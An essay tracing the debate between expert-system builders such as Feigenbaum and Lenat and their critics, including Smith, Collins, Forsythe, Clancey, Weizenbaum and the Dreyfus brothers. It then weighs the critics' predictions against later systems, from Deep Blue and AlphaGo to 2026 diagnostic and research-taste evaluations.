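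When a revised version of the paper appeared in 1991, Smith answered it in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, objecting that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to entering a million pieces of it, with almost no theory in between. In particular, he said, they had not explained how the meaning of an entry depends on the situation in which someone uses it. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the field already had plenty of theories and needed large experiments. McCarthy agreed with them that common sense was important but was closer to Smith about what was missing. In his 1983 review of *The Fifth Generation* for *Reason*, he reported asking who at Japan's national project was working on common sense and learning that no one was. He thought progress would need scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule.

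### A correct program with the wrong model

Computer scientists sometimes prove mathematically that a program is correct. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Smith argued that such a proof shows only that the program agrees with its specification, which describes a simplified model of the world. The program acts on the world itself, and there is no theory for determining when the model fits.

Suppose a program sets drug doses using a model in which the right dose depends on age and weight. A proof could show that the program always calculates the dose the model calls for. But a patient may have failing kidneys, which the model leaves out, and the dose would then be dangerous even though the program was correct. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, and a more careful programmer would not catch it without knowing that kidney function affects the dose.

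Smith's main example was a real event. In October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not allowed for. Officers doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, a fact the radar system's model did not include.

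Builders of expert systems could reply that they never relied on proofs. Comparing MYCIN's advice with that of specialists, as Yu and colleagues did, tests the model as well as the program. But the trial used written summaries, so the step from the world to the model had already been taken before MYCIN or the people it was compared with started work.

Davis's point about human experts applies here too, since doctors also use simplified models of the body. But for Smith, the difference was that a doctor is at the bedside and can see that something is wrong with the patient even when the calculation is correct. This objection is a strong reason not to let an expert system act unsupervised, but not a reason to avoid such systems altogether. MYCIN's builders had designed it to advise a physician, who could reject its recommendation.

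### What the users know

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, thought both sides were looking for expertise in the wrong place. In the early 1970s he had studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone. The groups that got one working had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and who passed on things they hadn't written down and sometimes didn't know they knew. Collins concluded that even in physics much knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by joining.

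In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that computers can still be useful because their users make up for what they lack. A calculator that converts a height of 69 inches into centimetres shows 175.26. Anyone who grew up among people who measure their height will say "175", because a hundredth of a centimetre means nothing in a person's height. The user corrects the answer so easily that the calculator seems to have produced the right answer on its own. Doctors do the same for MYCIN when they fit an untidy case to its vocabulary and when they decide whether its advice makes sense.

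In *Embedded or embodied?* (Collins, 1996), a review of the latest edition of Hubert Dreyfus's book on what computers can't do, Collins accepted Dreyfus's predictions but disputed much of the theory behind them. Dreyfus had argued that computers are suited to formal subjects such as mathematics but not to everyday life. Collins objected that science and mathematics also depend on social knowledge, and that Dreyfus had never examined them as critically as he examined culture. He added that Dreyfus had overlooked how much computers seem able to do once users fill the gaps, so his theory had trouble explaining why some of them work.

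They also disagreed about whether intelligence requires a body. Dreyfus thought an intelligent machine would need something like a human body, because so much of what people understand comes from moving about and handling things. Lenat had cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind and had never used her hands but had learned a great deal from books that others read to her. Collins argued that a community without human bodies would never have developed human language, but that this doesn't mean every member needs a complete body to learn it. He thought the important question was whether a machine could be socialised, or brought into a community so that it picked up what the members know.

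Knowledge engineers readily accepted that users contribute something. McCarthy had said as much about MYCIN, and Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that people and programs would one day work together so closely that it would be wrong to locate the intelligence "in the program". Collins went further and thought this was already true of ordinary calculators. A successful trial of an expert system used by doctors is therefore evidence about the doctors and the program together, and the same program might do much worse with users who lack their training.

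Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, studied knowledge engineers by watching them work and talking to them about what they did. She did much of her fieldwork in Feigenbaum's group, the Knowledge Systems Laboratory. In *Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, Forsythe and Buchanan (1989) described pitfalls they had seen in the engineers' interviews with experts. Some came from poor interviewing technique and others from how the engineers thought about knowledge.

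She took the second kind further in two articles published in 1993. The engineers spoke of knowledge as something an expert has and an interviewer can extract, and they tended to rely on what experts said about their work without watching them do it. When they described their own jobs, they counted building programs as real work but often left out the meetings, phone calls and laboratory upkeep that took up much of their day. Forsythe linked this habit to brittleness, which the engineers called falling off "the knowledge cliff". She argued that people who leave the social and practical side out of accounts of their own work are likely to leave it out of accounts of an expert's work too, so the program will lack it.

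The engineers saw the cliff as a purely technical problem. Forsythe's observations are good evidence that they had a narrow idea of work, and she gives a plausible account of how this could have harmed their programs. To show that it did, someone would have had to build two systems for the same job, one from interviews and one from watching experts at work, and compare how they failed. The Stanford group deserves credit because Buchanan, who had helped build both DENDRAL and MYCIN, joined her in the earlier study.

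### Experts who cannot state their rules

By the late 1980s, knowledge engineers themselves had grown wary of what experts told them. *First Generation Expert Systems* (1988), a survey of interviewing and other techniques, found that builders often gave too much weight to textbooks and to experts' accounts of how they solved problems. If an expert's explanations are unreliable, engineers can collect the expert's decisions instead.

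Donald Michie, who had founded artificial intelligence research at Edinburgh, was the leading advocate of deriving rules from examples. An expert who can't explain how to classify cases can usually still classify them, and a program can look for rules that reproduce the answers. In the late 1970s Michie set the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan a problem about a chess endgame, and Quinlan wrote a program called ID3 in response. It started with a collection of positions, each described by a list of features and labelled as lost or not lost. ID3 found the feature that best separated the two groups and split the collection on it, then did the same with each part until all the positions in a part had the same label. This produced a tree of questions in which each path amounted to an if-then rule.

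Michie's school liked to cite a trial at the University of Illinois in which Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky (1980) produced two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They got one set by questioning a plant pathologist and the other by running a program on several hundred diagnosed plants. On new cases, the program's rules put the right disease first about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for the rules from the interviews.

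This result supports the Dreyfuses' view that experts are poor at stating what they know, but counts against their conclusion that a program made of rules must be mediocre. It is a much weaker answer to Winograd. People had chosen the features that described each plant, and the program couldn't discover a feature they had omitted, however much data it had about the others. McCarthy had seen the same problem in Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting numbers. Some of the skill it needed depended on recognising a certain kind of strategic situation, and no setting of the numbers corresponded to that. Induced trees could also be so large and tangled that experts couldn't follow them. Michie's colleagues got round this by having the expert first divide the problem into smaller ones, which brought back part of the interview.

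William Clancey drew a different lesson from similar difficulties. He had worked on MYCIN and built the tutoring program whose students could make so little sense of its rules. By around 1990 he had decided that knowledge engineers misunderstood what they were making. He argued that a set of rules is a model of some system in the world, such as the human body or a factory, and of how people deal with it. The expert is an informant who has watched that system for years, and the rules need not exist in the expert's head. Clancey thought engineers had come to believe they did by working backwards from the computer. Because a program stores and retrieves rules, they had found it natural to suppose that people do too.

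One of Clancey's examples was a computer at Stanford that crashed every autumn. The first October rain soaked the telephone lines to Santa Cruz, which then sent the machine a flood of false signals. Someone who had been around for a few years would know this, even though a wiring diagram would not show it. Clancey thought that much of an expert's value lies in this kind of experience with how a thing behaves in its surroundings. He wanted engineers to work with social scientists and users on tools for particular workplaces.

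Clancey gave up Feigenbaum's theory of compiled knowledge but kept the programs. If a knowledge base is only a model, it just has to be good enough for its purpose, and the Dreyfuses' argument about the mind does not settle whether it is. But Clancey also believed that people create new ways of seeing and acting as they go along, and that no stock of written descriptions, however large, would give a machine the same flexibility. Lenat disagreed with him about this, and so did more conventional colleagues. Two of these colleagues, Jacobijn Sandberg and Bob Wielinga, saw "no strong reasons to leave the traditional paradigm", and Clancey replied at length in *Representations of Knowing* (1992). *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (1996) listed existing tools, including machine learning, that might cope with knowledge that changes from one context to another, and pointed out that the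 field still needed an experiment to test whether they did.

### Weizenbaum and *The Fifth Generation*

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT cared less about whether the programs would work than about what people wanted them for. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book for *The New York Review of Books* in October 1983. In the book, they imagined a robot that would keep old people company and never tire of their stories, and they mentioned patients who were more candid with a computer than with a doctor. Weizenbaum asked why nobody wanted to find out what was wrong with the doctors. He thought people too often used computers to avoid looking at a problem.

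Weizenbaum also objected to the book's military side. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had called for a large American project to match Japan's, and quoted a Pentagon official who would pay for one if somebody could think of "a good defense application". They said there were other compelling reasons, but Weizenbaum could find none in the forty pages that followed. He warned students that most of the companies most eager to hire them were working on faster and more reliable ways to kill people. He gave no figures for this, though Feigenbaum and McCorduck did devote a chapter to national defense and looked forward to far more capable "smart" weapons.

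Feigenbaum and McCorduck answered in December with a short open letter to Weizenbaum, whom they called "our old pal". They wrote that the robot companion was an obvious joke and offered to build him an expert system that could recognise one. They answered his complaints about the uses of computers by saying that reading and writing had also made a great deal of wickedness possible. This is a fair answer to anyone who condemns a technology because some people misuse it, but Weizenbaum had asked who was paying for this one and why, and they did not mention military money. He wrote back that it hardly mattered whether the robot was a joke, since he expected someone to build it.

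## How have the critics' predictions turned out?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus made four predictions definite enough to check. In *Mindless Machines* (1984), they wrote that no program using rules taken from experts would ever surpass those experts, and that most expertise depends on human qualities no machine can ever mimic. In 1985, Hubert offered to bet that the dispute over artificial intelligence would be over within 20 years. Around 1997, the brothers expected that by the end of the century researchers would stop trying to build intelligence from rules and features.

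### What became of expert systems

The Dreyfus brothers claimed that programs using rules taken from experts would not perform as well as the experts. This was probably false when they published it. By Feigenbaum's account, DENDRAL usually beat the experts on a few molecular families, and MYCIN had narrowly outscored the specialists in its trial. The claim is more accurate for broad fields such as internal medicine, where INTERNIST-I missed more diagnoses than the doctors.

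Commercially, expert systems did much worse than their promoters had hoped, though a few paid for themselves many times over. R1, the program that checked computer orders, became known as XCON. By the late 1980s, the Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that XCON and related programs saved it about $40 million a year. But XCON had grown to roughly 10,000 rules, and staff had to revise about 40 per cent of them every year because Digital kept changing its products.

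MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals. A doctor would have had to type answers to dozens of questions at a terminal connected to a research computer, and nobody knew who would be liable if the advice was wrong.

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) reports a telephone survey of what had happened to commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, and about a third were still thriving. The market was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted. Systems were usually abandoned because users didn't accept them, the developers left, nobody took over maintenance, or the company's priorities changed, rather than because they had failed technically or financially.

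Other surveys give different impressions. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, some of which cut tasks from days to minutes. But it drew on published papers, and people are more likely to write up successes than failures. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found very little use of expert systems, and much of that was for routine work.

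This gives the Dreyfuses less support than the failure rate alone might suggest. If a company drops a working program because its developers have left, that is no evidence about how experts think. Maintenance problems are more relevant. *AI memories*, a retrospective on the industry, blames the difficulty of debugging large collections of rules and the assumption that the rules already existed in experts' heads, the very assumption the Dreyfuses had attacked. Still, XCON's rules changed mainly because Digital's computers did, and a human expert would have had to keep up with the new models too.

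Some of the decline of expert systems was only apparent. In a discussion among expert-system pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Reid Smith said that conference papers had stopped discussing expert systems because the technique was no longer new, just as papers didn't mention using Fortran, an old programming language. Feigenbaum added that his own laboratory had started calling its programs "knowledge-based systems" in the 1980s.

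### Did researchers give up?

In a 1985 *Science 85* profile, *The Black Knight of A.I*, Hubert Dreyfus predicted that within 20 years either AI researchers would clearly be on the right track or nobody would be interested any more. He suspected that they would have stopped trying, because their approach would look as wrong-headed as alchemy.

By 2005 neither had happened. Many researchers had moved from hand-written rules to statistical methods that learn from data, but the field as a whole remained active, and Lenat's team was still adding common sense to Cyc. Hubert Dreyfus would have lost the bet, but his hunch was about half right, since few people still hoped to write down all human understanding as rules.

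Dreyfus and Dreyfus's later prediction, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, was more precise because it concerned only "rules and features". They were right about the field's direction, but that approach lost its dominance rather than disappearing.

In the 1985 profile, Hubert also complained that scientists misled people by saying that computers would soon be smarter than we are and that we would then have to worry about controlling them. If "soon" meant the next few years, he was right, as no program of the time came close. But his reason for dismissing the idea was more general. He thought scientists would never find rules precise enough to describe how people think. That reason is less convincing now, because today's most capable systems learn from data and do not need anyone to find such rules.

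### Chess without the masters' thinking

In 1984 the brothers cited chess as evidence for their case. David Levy, a British international master, had bet £500 in 1968 that no computer could beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet by three and a half games to one and a half. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion, four games to none. Levy concluded that programs were much further from beating the human world champion than he had thought, and suggested that programmers might do better if they studied how chess masters think.

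Thirteen years later Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov mainly by doing the opposite. It examined around 200 million positions a second, while a human master looks at a few promising moves. Its builders also included some human knowledge, and one of the pioneers at the Computer History Museum meeting described computer chess of that era as rule-based reasoning combined with very powerful search.

Deep Blue won without a master's intuition or a complete set of a master's rules, so the Dreyfuses could be right about how chess masters think and still be wrong about whether a machine could beat them.

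Deep Blue also poses a problem for Feigenbaum, who had ranked general methods well below specialist knowledge. It relied mainly on search, a general method made effective by enough computing power.

### Learning from examples

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training means adjusting the weights until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples.

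Suppose a unit receives two inputs, both equal to 1, through weights of 0.2 and 0.5. Its output is 0.7. If the correct answer is 1, the output is 0.3 too low. A simple learning rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error multiplied by that weight's input. If the fraction is a tenth, both weights rise by 0.03 and the output becomes 0.76. Repeating this brings the output closer to 1.

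Useful networks have layers of "hidden" units between the input and the output. Backpropagation calculates how changing each weight would affect the final error, so that training can adjust all the weights. People choose the examples and the network's layout, but nobody writes rules for the task.

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, built early neural networks called perceptrons in the 1950s. Interest collapsed around 1970, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in a book that the simplest kind had severe limits. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) argued that people had read far too much into the proof, which did not cover networks with hidden layers. The Dreyfuses welcomed the revival of networks in the 1980s. If the networks succeeded, they would show that a machine can behave intelligently without a theory of the world, as the Dreyfuses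 believed people do.

But the Dreyfus brothers doubted that networks would generalise as people do. A network has to treat new cases like old ones of the same type, and what counts as the same type is not obvious. In 1992 they retold a story, which they called a legend, about an army network trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did well until researchers tried it on new photographs. All the training pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. They also pointed out that two networks can agree on every training example and still disagree about a new case.

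They thought a network might need a brain like ours and a human upbringing to share people's sense of what is similar. In 1988 they had added human needs and emotions, and a body that can get hurt. They were more hopeful about isolated fields such as chess, where they saw "no obvious theoretical reason" for networks to fail. Even there, they expected that a network would need something like the concepts a human beginner learns before it could gain from large numbers of examples.

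The critics were right about isolated games but wrong about how a network would have to learn them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined neural networks with search, beat one of the world's best Go players. It was trained on human games, but a later version learned only by playing against itself. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Paul Harmon noted that the system made moves that expert players had considered and rejected, and that a leading player then adopted them.

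Feigenbaum said that when his group interviewed a doctor, they wanted "a gold bar", meaning the facts and the rules of good judgement packaged together. He contrasted this with modern systems, which use "gold dust" and need about 100,000 labelled examples. His group had only a couple of hundred cases for its lung program, each with a doctor's explanation, and far less computing power. Interviewing experts was therefore partly a way of coping with a shortage of data, regardless of what the engineers believed about the mind.

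### Does a network's skill break down into rules?

A trained network might still contain something like rules that nobody wrote. In 1988 the Dreyfuses considered a small network that the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its hidden units roughly matched features that people use, such as nationality or generation, but most had no clear meaning. The brothers accepted that one could always say a unit detected some "highly abstract" feature and invent a name for it. But teaching the network one more fact could change what the unit detected, so they did not think a list of such features amounted to a theory of the subject.

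Researchers can now look inside much larger networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

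The Dreyfuses said much the same of human experts, who they claimed recite beginners' rules when an interviewer presses them. But here the model's actual method also broke down into steps that people can describe. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is unclear how much of the model's skill can be broken down this way.

### Machines and experts in 2026

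Medicine allows a fairly direct comparison with the 1980s. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft's researchers had tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The cases come from the same series of hospital case conferences that supplied the 19 patients in the INTERNIST-I trial. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

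The system has to request information and order tests step by step. A single language model plays the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and the last checks the reasoning for consistency. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a patient who kept falling, had weak legs and bleeding gums, and had lost teeth. The language model GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

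*Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the doctors in the comparison were generalists. A hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists, so the result doesn't show that MAI-DxO beats the best doctors for each case. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), an earlier Microsoft announcement, claimed a lead of more than four to one, but over doctors who had to work without references.

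EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not show any effect on patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study. Until then, the Dreyfuses' objection to written cases applies, because neither MAI-DxO nor the doctors saw a patient.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to choose good experiments, a kind of judgement that seems further from following rules. The test has eight open-ended problems from AI research. The AI model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Every model uses the same coding agent, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

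A researcher whose experiments match the expert's result with half the computing counts as twice as good. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the human standard, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though their final scores have improved much more slowly.

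TasteVal gives models the problems, and models seem weaker at deciding which problems are worth studying. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This kind of judgement is hard to score because experts often disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, and estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only about 77 per cent of the time.

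The prediction that machines could never mimic most expertise has therefore fared badly, at least if mimicking an expert means getting equally good results. Diagnosis and designing experiments are central to expert work, and these systems do both without a body or anything personally at stake. Choosing what to work on may still be an exception, although the models are being compared there with unusually accomplished people.

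### Later verdicts on Dreyfus

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found the criticisms in Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND impressively accurate, especially for an outsider to the field. He had noticed that early successes in AI kept leading to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and he correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade. Their judgement applies to his scepticism about the programs of the 1960s, not to his and Stuart Dreyfus's claims about what machines could never do.

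Philosophers influenced by Martin Heidegger, on whom Dreyfus drew heavily, have defended Dreyfus in a different way. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that Dreyfus was partly wrong about the engineering, because language models can pick out what is relevant in a sentence without an endless series of rules for applying rules. But Shakeri argues that the models lack care, Heidegger's term for the way things matter to a person whose own life is at stake. On this account, a model can give one interpretation a probability of 60 per cent and another 40, but it can't recognise that a situation calls for commitment instead of calculation.

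This may be a real difference between people and machines, but it is hard to test. A language model can write that a decision should not rest on calculation. Shakeri would reply that the words mean nothing to the model, but that argument is no longer about performance, which was the subject of the Dreyfuses' forecasts.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that the lack of care makes models produce fluent falsehoods. Asked to explain what Aristotle learned from Galileo, a model might write a plausible essay, although Aristotle lived some 1,900 years earlier. They say that people make sense of the world partly through the order of events, while a model has only relations between words.

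They admit that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to added checks that hide the underlying flaw. If every improvement counts as hiding the flaw, it is hard to see what result could count against them. They also say that a model cannot withhold an answer, because it must always produce another word. But the next words can be "I don't know" or a request for more evidence. In the scurvy case, MAI-DxO asked for a vitamin C test before settling on a diagnosis.
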